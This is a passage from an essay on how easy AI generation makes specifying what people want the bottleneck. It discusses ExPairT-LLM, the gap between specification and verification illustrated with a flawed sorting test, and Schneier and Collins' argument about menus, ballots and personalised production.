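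*ExPairT-LLM* (2025) goes further and has a language model make the comparisons. It shows the model two sets of outputs for the same inputs, asks which is better, and runs a tournament between programs grouped by behavior. This takes no effort from the user and should work well if the request already determines the answer. A person still has to decide a question like whether a list of North American countries should include the Caribbean ones, which Prasad and colleagues give as an example of a request with no single correct answer.

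### Specifying and verifying

The specification bottleneck is easy to confuse with the difficulty of verification, which means checking that an output meets the specification. "Never show one customer another customer's address" takes a few seconds to write, but checking that a large program obeys it could take weeks. With the breakfast picture, specification is the harder part, because the advertiser can check for an oak table at a glance but may struggle to say what else they want.

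Verification becomes more pressing when generation is easy, because there is more to check, but AI can do part of that work. A computer can run thousands of tests on a program, or check a mathematical proof that the program meets its specification. *The Specification Spectrum* questions whether this removes the problem. To prove that a program is correct, someone has to define "correct" exactly, and for a messy real-world application this can be harder than writing the program. Even a fully verified core has to exchange data with databases and other software that nobody has verified.

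The essay's own example of a better test shows how a specification can fail. For a program that sorts lists, it suggests generating thousands of random lists and checking that each item in the result is no larger than the next. A program that always returned an empty list would pass every time, because an empty list contains nothing out of order. The specification is missing a requirement that the sorted list contain the same items as the original. Using more computing power to test more lists would not reveal this omission, but a person who saw one example would notice it at once.

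### Beyond menus and ballots

So far, easy generation seems to create extra work for whoever has to say what they want. In *AI and Lossy Bottlenecks* (2023), the security expert Bruce Schneier and the AI researcher Tantum Collins hope for the opposite. They argue that people have always had to reduce complicated wishes to a few coarse options, because nobody could produce something different for everyone. Diners choose from a menu when they could discuss dinner with the chef, and voters with detailed views on hundreds of issues choose between two parties, or at best four or five.

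Choosing one of 32 dishes conveys at most 5 bits of information, and voting for one of four parties conveys at most 2. Saying more has been mostly pointless because restaurants and elections had no way to use the extra detail. Schneier and Collins think AI could remove this limit by storing detailed accounts of what people want and matching them with equally detailed accounts of what producers can do. They suggest clothes made to each person's taste and measurements, software that redesigns its interface for each user, and an AI system that votes on many issues in a person's name.

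This is consistent with the idea that specification is becoming the bottleneck. When a catalogue printer could use only stock photographs, an advertiser's opinions about the morning light in a kitchen didn't matter. Once a model can draw any kitchen, those opinions affect the picture, so they become worth expressing. People may therefore spend more time specifying what they want than they used to and still be better off.

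How far this extends depends on what else limits the options. Several readers of the essay objected that restaurants limit their menus mainly to keep the kitchen manageable, since cooks have to buy ingredients in advance and finish a whole table's dishes together. Better communication with diners wouldn't change that. Pictures and programs are better candidates because generating them doesn't involve these constraints. Politics is a harder case than restaurants. Schneier and Collins themselves worry about giving an AI system such intimate information, and they don't want it to replace public deliberation, which can change what voters want as well as record it.

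One reader asked how people are supposed to know their favourite food without trying new ones. A menu also suggests dishes that the diner would never have thought to request, and choosing from it takes much less effort than describing a meal from scratch. Varied first drafts from an image generator can help an advertiser in the same ways, as long as the advertiser can still ask for a kitchen that isn't among them.
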